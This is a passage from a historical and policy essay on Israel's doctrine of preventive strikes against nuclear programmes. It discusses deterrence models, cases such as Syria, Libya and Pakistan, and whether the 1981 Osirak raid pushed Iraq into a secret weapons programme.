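The threat stops governments with a V between 20 and 98 from starting a programme, and leads those with a V above 98 to run one in secret. It also makes the latter less likely to succeed, since a secret programme produces a bomb only 38% of the time. Because the same threat can have both effects, evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

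The example also suggests that Israel should put its effort into detecting secret programmes rather than making strikes more certain. If it became certain to strike every programme it found, the threshold for secret building would rise only from 98 to 111, because it would still miss most secret programmes. If instead it doubled its chance of detecting a secret programme to 0.6, the threshold would rise to about 149, and hiding would no longer be better than building openly. If Israel could never find a secret programme, the threshold would fall to 60. That is still well above 20, because the danger to open sites would force states to build in secret, which is more expensive and less reliable.

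One weakness of this calculation is that it treats V as fixed. A government that expects to be bombed has more reason to want nuclear weapons. If the threat raised V from 90 to 100, it would fail to deter a government it would otherwise have stopped.

### Assurance

The example so far assumes that a government that abstains is not attacked. Suppose instead that it faces a 30% chance of an attack that does 30 units of damage, an expected loss of 9. If only abstainers face this extra risk, abstaining is now worth −9, and the threshold for secret building falls from about 98 to about 74. Governments with a V between about 74 and 98, which the threat previously deterred, now start secret programmes, even though Israel is as able and willing to strike them as before.

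A deterrent threat therefore has to come with an assurance. Israel's 1981 announcement offered none. Olmert came closer to giving one after the 2007 raid, when he sent Assad a message that Israel planned no further action.

A promise to leave a government alone if it gives up its nuclear programme is hard to make credible, because without the programme the government is less able to punish the other side for breaking that promise. Israel has made such a promise even less credible by calling for the overthrow of Iran's regime and objecting to conventional missiles.

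### What the formal models add

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask when a shift in power leads to preventive war. Earlier theorists mostly had in mind shifts caused by economic growth, which a government can hardly stop to satisfy a rival. A nuclear programme is different because a government chooses to start it. Debs and Monteiro show that if a rival can see that choice perfectly, the threat of war deters the government from starting a programme, and peace prevails. In the worked example, this means setting both p and q to 1. Building openly then always loses 50 and building secretly always loses 60, so nobody builds.

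If a rival cannot see a government investing in nuclear weapons, the government may try to finish one before the rival finds out. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Poor intelligence therefore weakens deterrence by giving a state that builds in secret a better chance of escaping attack. It also gives a state less assurance that it will be safe if it builds nothing, since it could be attacked by mistake.

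Inspections could reduce that second danger, but a refusal to allow them is ambiguous. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) model a state that can either open its facilities or refuse and risk a strike. Only that state knows how much an inspection would harm it, for example by exposing military secrets, so it may refuse to protect secrets other than a nuclear programme.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a threatening state that decides repeatedly, over time, whether to attack. The state monitors the programme through imperfect intelligence and, if the two sides have no agreement, attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. War is worth fighting only if the shift in the balance of power caused by the bomb would outweigh the losses from the war.

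An early version of the model, which Bas helped to write, appears in Coe (2012), *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, a Harvard dissertation. The builder has to clear two technical hurdles, each by trial and error. The watcher attacks if it learns that the builder has cleared the first, but it may also attack if it hears nothing for too long. Suppose that in each period the builder has a 30% chance of clearing the first hurdle and a 10% chance of clearing the second. Under Coe's formula, the probability that the builder has cleared only the first hurdle is 28% after one period without news, 47% after two and 77% after five. If the chance of clearing the second hurdle is 50% instead, the probability never rises above 43%, because a builder who had cleared the first would probably have a bomb already.

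Much therefore depends on chance. The Soviet Union surprised the United States by getting a bomb in 1949. Israel received clear intelligence about the reactors in Iraq and Syria and attacked them. In the 1990s the United States prepared several times to attack Iraq, until inspectors found its nuclear work was still rudimentary.

In the early version, a government with no agreement to restrain it always starts a programme, because the programme costs it nothing directly and a bomb would win it concessions. The threat of war affects only how far the programme gets. An agreement can stop a programme from starting, depending mainly on how well the other side can detect cheating. But the prospect of a deal can also encourage a programme, because a government that has made progress may be able to trade it away for better terms.

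In the published model, better monitoring can also encourage proliferation. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that a state that can see how little progress a rival has made will hold off attacking, and the rival may then succeed before the next warning. In the worked example, better detection always discourages building, because the example assumes that Israel strikes early programmes as readily as late ones. Israel's record against reactors is closer to that assumption, since Israel has wanted to bomb them before start-up, even when a weapon was years away.

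Bas and Coe also compared their model with historical data. In peacetime, about 6% of cases ended in a preventive attack when a bomb was thought to be less than four years away, against 1.9% when it was thought to be further off. Governments seriously considered an attack more than fourteen times as often in the first group. These figures support the claim that attackers wait until a bomb is close, but attacks were rare in both groups.

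The 2012 version treats every attack as a war that ends the contest, so it is a poor guide to what happens after a limited strike like the Osirak raid, when the target still has its scientists and can try again.

### Syria and Libya: two governments that started anyway

The value of q varies greatly between countries. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds that attacks are most likely when the two states have fought before and the target is a dictatorship. When he wrote, every non-nuclear state whose programme had been attacked was undemocratic. A programme that depends on a single plant is also more tempting to attack than one spread over many.

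On all these counts, Syria should have expected an attack. It had fought Israel in several wars, the Assad family ruled it, and its programme depended on one reactor. Its leaders also knew that Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. They began Al Kibar anyway, which is the doctrine's clearest failure to deter.

The most likely explanation is that Assad placed a high value on a bomb (V) and expected a low probability of being stopped (p). Israel had nuclear weapons and held the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria in 1967, and Syria's main protector, the Soviet Union, had collapsed in 1991. North Korea was willing to supply a reactor without telling the IAEA, and Assad must have thought he could finish it before anyone noticed.

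Syria's precautions, such as the false roof and the use of messengers, suggest that it took the danger of attack seriously. Other governments would also have objected to a North Korean reactor in Syria, so Israel was not the only reason for secrecy. But if fear of an Israeli strike influenced the design, the doctrine affected how Syria built the reactor, though it did not deter Syria from building it.

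Nobody has found a Syrian replacement for the Al Kibar reactor. In his INSS essay, Yadlin attributes this partly to events that diverted attention and money from nuclear work, above all the civil war. But that war began in 2011, more than three years after the raid, so it cannot explain Syria's inactivity before then. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that a state with a small nuclear industry may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and have trouble finding a supplier. Syria fits this description, so this may be another reason.

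The threat also failed to keep Libya from starting a programme. Begin joked in 1981 about dealing with Gaddafi "another time", but Gaddafi did not become more cautious after Osirak. According to Fuhrmann, he wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in retaliation and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but neither was interested. In the late 1990s Libya began buying centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Israel did not know about the purchases, so as far as Israel was concerned, p was close to zero for Libya.

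Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Israel's threat of force explains little of this decision, because Israel had not found the programme and so could not threaten it. Other pressures are more likely explanations. Sanctions had isolated Libya for years after the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie. The United States had invaded Iraq that March, and in October a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was intercepted.

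Scholars disagree about how much the invasion of Iraq mattered. Coe writes that Washington never threatened Libya with war over its nuclear programme, although Gaddafi could infer a threat from the invasion. Braut-Hegghammer notes that Libya had itself offered to trade its nuclear capabilities for better relations. This fits Coe's point that a government may value a programme partly for what it can get by giving it up.

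Gaddafi's later fate made it harder to assure other rulers that they would be safe if they gave up their nuclear programmes. In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air strikes. NATO intervened because of his attacks on civilians, not his old nuclear programme, but any ruler considering a similar bargain could see that giving up the programme had not protected him.

### Pakistan: a threat that nobody carried out

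Pakistan began its programme too early for Begin's 1981 declaration to have prevented it. The National Security Archive (2010), a private research group in Washington, says Pakistan secretly decided to seek the bomb after India defeated it in 1971. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that Pakistanis would "eat grass" to get the bomb. His successors regarded the bomb as a matter of national survival, so they probably valued it far too highly for a threat to deter them.

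Western intelligence was also slow to find Pakistan's centrifuge programme, which used plans that Khan had stolen from the Netherlands. From 1974 to 1978 American analysts assumed that Pakistan would make plutonium, and they thought it highly unlikely that a state could build a centrifuge plant in secret. British customs officials exposed the project in 1978 after noticing suspicious purchases, but by then Pakistan had acquired much of the technology.

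In May 1979 Begin wrote to Thatcher that for Israelis the programme "could, one day, become a mortal danger", and warned that Gaddafi might get hold of the weapons. The Wilson Center's *PM Begin writes to Margaret Thatcher in 1979* (2014) reports that the Foreign Office was unimpressed and saw the letter as a chance to raise Israel's own nuclear status. The letter complicates Yadlin's definition of the doctrine, which covers only states that call for Israel's destruction. Two years before he announced the doctrine, Begin was already worried about a state outside that group, largely because of that state's friends.

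The best contemporary evidence that Israel considered an attack is an American record of remarks made on 14 September 1979 by Charles Van Doren, an official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He discussed "apparent Israeli consideration of military action against Pakistan" and said the United States had not discussed pre-emption plans with Israel, according to Rediff's *Israel considered destroying Pak n-facilities in 1979* (2004). The word "apparent" leaves it unclear how far Israel had got.

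Someone then attacked Pakistan's suppliers. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Swiss newspaper, lists bombings in 1981 at the home of a senior employee of Cora Engineering in Switzerland and at a factory. An unknown group that said it opposed nuclear weapons in South Asia claimed responsibility. The historian Adrian Hänni thinks Mossad was almost certainly involved but has no conclusive proof, according to EurAsian Times' *How Israeli Spy Agency Mossad Tried To ‘Bust’ Pakistan’s Nuke Program*.

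Evidence that Israel considered an air strike on the enrichment plant at Kahuta is weaker, and much of it comes from later recollections. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* recounts a claim by the Indian politician Subramaniam Swamy that in 1982 Israel asked him to find out whether India would let Israeli aircraft land and refuel on the way. Dawn's *Israel planned to hit Kahuta from India's Jamnagar base* summarises a book by the journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, which says that Indian officers secretly visited Israel in February 1983 to buy equipment for jamming Kahuta's air defences, and that Israel later proposed a raid of its own from an Indian base.

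There is better evidence of India's own planning. In 1981 its air force studied whether it could attack Kahuta, according to Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*. In the summer of 1984 the CIA warned that an Indian strike was "a near-term possibility" and would probably lead to full-scale war. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reproduces the warning, and Burr's summary of it does not mention Israel.

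Accounts also differ on whether the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid. Fuhrmann writes that she did, but that the raid was called off at the last minute. Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, said in 2025 that she had not approved it and that the joint plan with Israel was "just talk". Business Today's *Ex-CIA officer confirms Indira Gandhi blocked India-Israel strike on Pak nuke site* (2025) notes that he had heard about the plan only second-hand. It is reasonably certain that Israel was alarmed and that India studied a strike, but an agreed joint plan remains unproven.

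Several obstacles prevented a strike. Kahuta is more than 3,000 kilometres from Israel, over three times as far as Osirak, so Israeli aircraft needed somewhere to refuel. India was the obvious place, but India risked more than Israel did. In Vienna in 1983 the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, Munir Ahmad Khan, told a senior Indian nuclear scientist that Pakistan would answer a raid by attacking India's nuclear centre at Trombay. Pakistan Today's *India, Israel almost attacked Kahuta* gives this as the reason India cancelled its plan. Losing Trombay would also have weakened India against China, and an attack would have angered Muslim countries that India wanted as friends.

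The United States was another obstacle to an attack, because it was sending weapons through Pakistan to the fighters resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. An attacker could not count on surprise. In September 1984 the American ambassador promised Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington would warn him at once of any sign of an Indian attack. Pakistan's vice chief of army staff, K. M. Arif, later said that "our friends" had told Pakistan what both India and Israel intended.

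Washington did set Pakistan a red line of its own that same month, when Reagan asked Zia to keep enrichment at or below 5%, enough for power-station fuel. Officials had debated whether to say plainly that aid would end if Pakistan exceeded the limit. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, wanted to make the threat explicit, but Reagan left it implicit in his letter. In his reply, Zia denied that Pakistan wanted a bomb and did not mention the 5% limit. The limit was precise and fairly clear, but Zia knew how much Washington needed him in Afghanistan.

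Under an agreement in force since 1991, India and Pakistan each promise not to attack the other's nuclear facilities. The agreement made a raid less likely, but it did not stop either country from building bombs.

### Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey: three governments without a bomb

Supporters of the doctrine might cite the region's larger states, which have all had reasons to want nuclear weapons but have not built them. Egypt seems their strongest example, because it fought Israel four times between 1948 and 1973 and had many scientists.

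Begin's declaration came too late to explain Egypt's main decision against nuclear weapons. Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but held back from ratifying it while Israel stayed outside the treaty. It made peace with Israel in March 1979 and ratified the treaty in February 1981, more than three months before the Osirak raid. By 1981 it also depended on American aid, which a weapons programme would have endangered. An earlier fear of Israeli attack may have influenced Egyptian leaders, since they knew about Operation Damocles.

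Egypt later bought a research reactor from Argentina that started up in 1997. Its output is 22 megawatts, about half of the 40 planned for Osirak. Israel did not attack it, despite Sharon's 1981 warning to Arab states. Both reactors were under safeguards, so Egypt's peace treaty with Israel probably explains much of the difference in Israel's response.

Saudi Arabia, which joined the NPT in 1988, would have had strong reasons not to seek nuclear weapons even if Israel had never threatened anyone. It had a small nuclear industry and relied for protection on the United States, which would have reacted very badly to a Saudi bomb. Pakistan was another possible source of protection. CIA analysts were already speculating in 1979 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with the Saudis, and the two countries signed a mutual defence agreement in September 2025.

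The doctrine may have affected Saudi Arabia indirectly, through its effect on Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a bomb. The value of a bomb to Riyadh therefore depends partly on whether Iran has one. If Israeli attacks keep Iran from getting a bomb, they lower that value without threatening the Saudis. According to Fuhrmann, King Abdullah, who ruled until 2015, supported raids on Iran's nuclear plants. This effect could matter more than any Saudi fear of an Israeli strike, but it lasts only as long as Iran has no bomb.

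Turkey is a useful comparison because the Israeli threat hardly applied to it. It has belonged to NATO since 1952, so an Israeli attack on a Turkish reactor would have been an attack on a NATO member. American nuclear bombs have also been based there for decades. Turkey ratified the NPT in 1980 and has not built a bomb, even though President Erdoğan complained in 2019 that other countries had nuclear missiles while Turkey was not allowed to have them. Its alliance is enough to explain why, and similar alliances help explain why Germany and Japan have not built bombs either.

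Algeria's case shows that diplomacy can also stop a suspicious project. News emerged in 1991 that China was secretly building a reactor there. Algeria was an undemocratic Arab state with no relations with Israel, yet Israel did not bomb the site. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war against each other. Under foreign pressure, Algeria accepted safeguards and then joined the NPT in 1995.

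### Why successful deterrence is hard to see

It is hard to tell whether the threat of an Israeli attack has kept a government from starting a nuclear weapons programme. If the work never began, inspectors have nothing to find, and the only evidence may be a decision that a few officials made in private. A ruler who gives up the idea of a bomb out of fear of Israel will not want to admit it. Failures of the threat are easier to identify because they leave physical evidence, such as a reactor, a crater or a shipment of centrifuges.

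The visible record can hide much of the threat's effect. In the worked example, six governments value a bomb at 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110. Without the threat, all but the first would build openly. With it, only the last builds, and it does so in secret. An outsider who saw five governments with no programme and one with a secret programme might well conclude that the threat had only made one government hide its programme, although it had also stopped four others from building.

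A supporter of the policy could just as easily make the opposite mistake and count all five abstainers as successes, including the one that never wanted a bomb. Abstaining by itself is weak evidence of deterrence, because most governments have no nuclear weapons and have never faced a threat of preventive attack.

To show that the threat worked, historians would need evidence that connects a particular decision with fear of a strike, such as the minutes of a meeting at which a ruler turned down a reactor and gave Osirak as the reason. Dates can sometimes rule out such a connection, as they largely do for Egypt's ratification of the NPT. Historians can read Saddam's records because an invading army captured them, but they have no comparable access to the deliberations of Egypt's or Saudi Arabia's rulers.

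## Whether the threat drives programmes into hiding: Iraq after 1981

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq found a secret nuclear bomb programme far larger than the project Israel had attacked ten years earlier. Critics of the Osirak raid see this as proof that it backfired. But Iraq had several reasons to hide its later work. Israel had destroyed its reactor and promised to destroy any replacement, and the NPT forbade Iraq to build a bomb in any case. The evidence about the programme is unusually rich, because several Iraqi scientists published memoirs, scholars interviewed others after the 2003 invasion, and American forces captured many of Saddam's records.

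### The programme before the raid

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, wrote a new history of the programme from Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to run it. She finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, quote her view that the most important result was "a transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts. They add that she thinks both the raid's defenders and its critics miss something, and that Iraq's case is too unusual to predict what an attack on another country would do.

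She describes the programme before June 1981 as in "drift", a word Ramberg quotes in his Arms Control Association essay. Iraq had no large facilities outside safeguards, and its scientists lacked steady political direction and a working organisation. In a Belfer Center policy brief, she writes that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a bigger reactor that inspectors did not visit, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself. Imad Khadduri, one of the scientists, told the Israeli news site Ynetnews that he and his colleagues were "only dabbling" with calculations before the attack, but afterwards expected an order to make the bomb, which soon came.

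This seems to conflict with Reiter's statement that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Reiter's source is the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability is disputed. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal called him a "professional liar", and Khadduri says Hamza had little to do with weapons research. Even if Saddam did give the order, it produced little in the eighteen months before the raid. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over whether to call Iraq's work in that period a weapons programme.

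### The secret programme

Saddam had put Jafar under arrest before the raid. In September 1981, three months after it, he released him and brought him back to work on the programme. According to Jafar's memoirs, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression "without something to deter them with", and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the NPT, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could go on visiting the ruins of Osirak and confirm that Iraq had no working reactor there, while the real programme grew hidden from them.

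According to Fanack, an online chronicle of the Middle East, Iraq decided to try to replace the reactor and learn to enrich uranium at the same time. The scientists' first choice for enrichment was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The method is slow and needs enormous magnets, but it does not require the very fast and precise rotors of a centrifuge.

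According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq divided the work among four groups under the code name Petrochemical 3. One group worked on centrifuges and on gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers. Another tried chemical and electromagnetic enrichment. A third, made up of computer modellers, supported them. The fourth handled "special tasks", which meant designing and building the bomb.

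In 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraq also began Project 182, a plan for a secret reactor to make plutonium. The engineers hoped to salvage heat exchangers, pumps and generators from the wreck of Osirak. Iraq had more or less abandoned the project by 1988, because enrichment needed the same resources. The IAEA later reported that work on the reactor had never got beyond theoretical studies.

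According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it, a rise of about 17 times in staff and 25 times in money. These figures need caution because they come from Jafar and Hamza, and Reiter does not explain whether the sums are annual budgets or totals. The Modern War Institute at West Point gives a tenfold increase in both. All these accounts describe enormous growth, but none gives yearly figures, which would help show how much of it the raid caused.

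The timing of the secret programme matters because Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988. By the summer of 1982 Iran had driven the invading Iraqi army out of most of its territory and was attacking in turn, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes in *Osirak Revisited* (2005) that the Iraqi scientists date the secret effort to the days just after the Israeli attack. He also quotes the Duelfer Report, the American government's 2004 study of Iraq's weapons, which says the raid and the failure to replace the reactor had pushed Iraq into clandestine enrichment "by the mid-1980s". Both dates could be right if Saddam decided quickly and the large spending came later. In that case the raid explains the decision better than it explains the programme's eventual size.

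### How far Iraq had come by 1991

| Part of the programme | State of progress |
|---|---|
| Centrifuges | One working in August 1990; Iraq planned 1,000, which Jafar expected by 1993 or 1994 |
| Bomb material | Imported reactor fuel, which the IAEA was monitoring; far too little of Iraq's own |
| Warhead | A design about 120 cm across was nearly complete, but hard engineering problems remained |
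| Missile | Iraq was developing one big enough to carry it 1,200 km, but not before 1993 |
| Test site | Candidate places in the south-west, not yet surveyed |

The details of the warhead, missile and test site come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. David Albright, the institute's president and a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995, and for three more every year from 1997. Jafar forecast only about 10 kilograms a year, enough by Albright's reckoning for roughly one bomb every two years.

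After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a single bomb from the reactor fuel it already had. The fuel included the 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that France had delivered in 1980, which had survived the Israeli raid. Iraq planned to enrich another 14 kilograms from 80% to 93% in about 50 centrifuges. Some UN inspectors thought the programme could have produced a device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because Iraq had not built the centrifuges and could not yet make the gas to feed them.

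Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq in 1991 as on the threshold of a nuclear capability. Iraq would still have needed about two to four years to make its own bomb material, so it was not a threshold state in the sense that Iran was in June 2025. But it had come much further than anyone outside the country realised. The 1991 bombing missed large parts of the programme, which inspectors then had to dismantle. The scale of the electromagnetic work shocked them most, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

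### Reiter's case against the raid

Reiter gives three reasons for doubting that the 1981 attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, any attempt to make it there would probably have ended the supply of fuel, and the attack may have made Saddam more determined.

Even at its low output, the reactor might have produced enough plutonium for a bomb before the Gulf War, if Iraq could have run it undisturbed. At the CIA's estimate of 1 kilogram a year, a reactor that started up at the end of 1981 would have produced 5 kilograms by the end of 1986 and 8 kilograms by the end of 1989.

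Reiter's argument about fuel explains why it probably could not. Even if Iraq had deceived the inspectors, its orders for extra fuel would have alerted France, which could have stopped deliveries. This depends on France being willing to lose an important customer. Reiter thinks it would have been, since France did not rebuild the reactor even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for it.

Reiter considers a 2004 article by Jeremy Tamsett the best-argued defence of the raid. Tamsett argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, and that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 because it failed to master enrichment in time. Braut-Hegghammer also thinks enrichment was the slower route. But Tamsett assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times Israel's own estimate. Reiter also says that in 1991 Iraq had not solved several problems it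 would have faced with any bomb, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core. If so, Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid.

Tamsett also argues that the raid drew attention to Iraq and made it harder for Iraq to buy equipment. Iraq's purchases in the 1980s are evidence against this. They included a high-speed camera from Japan, an X-ray machine from Germany for studying explosions, and centrifuge technology from West Germany.

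### The preventive war paradox

An attack can succeed militarily and still leave the attacker less safe. Scott Silverstone argues in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (2016) that governments tend to judge preventive attacks by what they destroy, when they should ask whether the peace that follows is more secure. The defeated side may try harder to rearm and take revenge, and other countries may join forces against an attacker they now fear.

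His main example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. In 1875 France was recovering quickly from its defeat by Germany four years earlier. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, expected a French war of revenge by 1877 and calculated that waiting for it would mean another 100,000 German deaths. Bismarck agreed that the danger was growing but would not attack. Newspaper talk of a German strike had been enough to make the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, explore an alliance with Russia. In 1887 Moltke wanted to attack Russia that winter, and Bismarck refused again. He told the crown prince that even a victory would leave Germany between two defeated powers, with Russia full of hatred.

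Since Germany did not start either war, nobody can know whether Bismarck's predictions were right. His opponents could also point out that Germany ended up fighting France and Russia together in 1914, though by then other leaders had governed it for 24 years.

Patrick Sullivan, the director of the Modern War Institute, applies the paradox to Osirak and calls the raid an operational success that could be considered a strategic failure. The paradox's claim that the target works harder fits Iraq well, but its claim about other countries does not, because the condemnation of Israel in 1981 had few lasting consequences. Sullivan also writes that Iraq had started turning bomb material into weapons by 1987, which cannot be true, since it had not yet made any. Israel never faced an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer concludes more carefully that preventive attacks can increase the long-term *risk* that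 the target gets a bomb. In Iraq's case the risk disappeared because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

### The case that the raid helped

Defenders of the raid can accept much of this, because their main argument is that it delayed the programme. Yadlin concedes in his INSS essay that a strike can speed up a programme, but he observes that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes stayed stalled for much longer than any technical estimate implied, because wars and other crises intervened. A short delay can be enough if something else stops the programme in the meantime.

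Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, argues that the raid ensured Saddam had no bomb during the war with Iran or the Gulf War, and that the delay was just long enough to keep him from ever getting one. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary in 1991, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the Gulf War easier. Estimates of the time gained vary widely. Ford puts it at at least five to ten years. Israel has claimed about a decade, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, and the former prime minister Ehud Barak spoke of up to fifteen years.

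Yadlin's measure of delay is open to question because it depends on what counts as the programme. Iraq never replaced Osirak, so the delay to the reactor was permanent, but it resumed its effort to build a bomb within months and with far more people. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* makes this objection to another article by Yadlin, in which he wrote that the two programmes never fully resumed.

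The effect on Iraq's suppliers is better evidence in the raid's favour. In August 1981 the US State Department's intelligence branch concluded that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily by limiting its access to material and technical help, according to The Independent. Iraq lost the French reactor and the foreign specialists who would have helped to run it, and had to work out much of the rest by itself. The newspaper attributes the end of Iraq's work with European nuclear firms to both the raid and the war with Iran. The intelligence branch also warned that the attack might have increased Iraq's interest in eventually getting a bomb.

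Defenders also doubt that inspections would have worked. Shai Feldman, an Israeli strategist, pointed out in a 1982 article that Iraq had kept the IAEA out once before, after the Iranian air raid, by saying the plant was unsafe. Reiter's answer is that the reactor could not run without foreign technicians. That is more convincing if Iraq only shut inspectors out for months than if it expelled the technicians as well. Khadduri also considered a full expulsion, and thought Iraq would have had too little fresh fuel for it to succeed.

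*Diplomacy Has Never Prevented Nuclear Proliferation*, published in June 2025 by the Jerusalem think tank JISS, goes further, arguing that only force or the threat of it has stopped states from getting nuclear weapons. Algeria is hard to reconcile with that claim, because it accepted safeguards in the early 1990s under diplomatic pressure. Iraq supports the claim only partly, since ending its programme took a full-scale war and years of intrusive inspections.

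### Saddam's earlier plans for a bomb

If Saddam had always intended to build a bomb, the raid may only have changed how he went about it. The best evidence of his intentions comes from a private meeting of senior officials on 27 March 1979, more than two years before the attack. *The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program* (Brands, 2011) describes his plan to get a nuclear weapon from "our Soviet friends" and use it to deter Israel from using its own. Iraq could then fight a long conventional war to recover the land that Arab states had lost in 1967.

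*Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki 2011) concludes that Saddam thought a bomb would make Iraq more secure but wanted it mainly for offensive purposes. This seriously weakens the claim that Israel created his interest in nuclear weapons. It also limits what Israel could have achieved by promising not to attack Iraq, because such a promise would not have given Saddam the land he wanted.

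The 1979 plan, though, was to obtain a weapon from the Soviet Union rather than build one. Moscow had no intention of supplying it, and Saddam had not yet given his own scientists the people or organisation to make one. He could therefore have wanted a weapon before he had a programme to build it. In 1981 he spoke to Jafar of needing something to deter Israel, which was a more defensive motive than he had given in 1979. This remark is weaker evidence, because Jafar published it more than twenty years later.

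### Separating the bombs from the threat

After June 1981, Iraq had to deal with both the bombing of its Osirak reactor and Begin's promise that Israel would strike any later programme. Accounts of Osirak usually treat the two as a single cause. Because of the bombing, Iraq would have lost the reactor and probably its supplier even if Israel had sworn never to attack again. The threat of further strikes gave Iraq a reason to build in a way that bombers could not find or easily destroy, and it gave the same reason to countries that Israel had never bombed.

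The features of the secret programme give some idea of which mattered more.

| Feature | Explained by the loss of Osirak? | Explained by fear of another strike? | Explained by the NPT and inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign reactor | Yes, as France would not rebuild it | Hardly, as Iraq wanted a new one | No |
| Enriching uranium | Yes | Partly, as it is easier to hide | Partly, for the same reason |
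| Dispersed and disguised buildings | No | Yes | Partly |
| Walls designed to blow away | No | Yes | No |
| Deceiving the IAEA | No | Partly | Yes |

The clearest sign that Iraq expected more air raids is the type of wall it learned to build. Reiter, relying partly on the former UN inspector Scott Ritter, writes that the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to put up buildings whose walls would give way in an explosion and leave the frame standing, so that they could rebuild quickly. Iraq would not have needed such walls to fool inspectors. The KGB also taught the Iraqis to spread out their plants and mask the heat that reconnaissance aircraft and satellites could detect.

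Concealment from inspectors is much weaker evidence that the threat of attack drives programmes into hiding. Enriching uranium for a bomb broke Iraq's commitments under the NPT, so Saddam would have had to hide it even if Israel had posed no threat. Governments hide weapons programmes for many reasons, including fear of sanctions. Israel hid the purpose of Dimona from the United States, a friendly country, and Libya bought centrifuges in secret although Israel had never bombed its nuclear sites.

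Iraq's lack of a foreign reactor does not show that it feared another strike either. It asked France to rebuild Osirak, even though a new reactor would have been as easy to bomb as the old one, but France did not rebuild it. Iraq may have wanted the reactor partly as cover for its secret work, but a government mainly concerned with avoiding Israeli bombs would hardly have asked for one.

Iraq also did not disperse all of its nuclear work. It housed the research on electromagnetic enrichment and gaseous diffusion at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre outside Baghdad where Osirak had stood. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha regularly but saw only what Iraq had declared. Keeping the research there helped Iraq deceive the IAEA, but gave it little protection from Israel's air force, which had bombed the site in 1981.

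Events before June 1981 suggest that the threat had much more effect once Israel had carried it out. In July 1980 Iraq's ambassador in Paris was already accusing Israel of planning to bomb the reactor, yet Iraq kept its main project at a single, well-known site. It dispersed its programme only after the raid. Ford writes that other governments also learned from the raid and hardened or duplicated their nuclear plants, so that later strikes would gain less time than the first. He adds that this raised the cost of going nuclear for every country in the region, which benefits Israel because some governments may be unwilling to pay it.

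In her policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that fear of another attack may discourage one government from seeking a bomb and persuade another that it needs a deterrent. She expects the outcome to depend partly on how advanced the programme is, with the most mixed results among states that are still learning to produce bomb material, as Iraq was. She also warns that a strike can lull the outside world into thinking the problem is solved. This happened after 1981, when Iraq let foreign governments believe that its nuclear ambitions had ended with the attack on Osirak.

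### What would have happened without the raid?

Nobody can observe the Iraq that Israel did not bomb, so each side has to imagine it.

| Argument | Iraq without the raid | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The raid prevented a bomb (Pollack, Tamsett) | Iraq makes enough plutonium at Osirak and has a weapon by 1991 | Workable plans from before June 1981 for deceiving the French and building a warhead |
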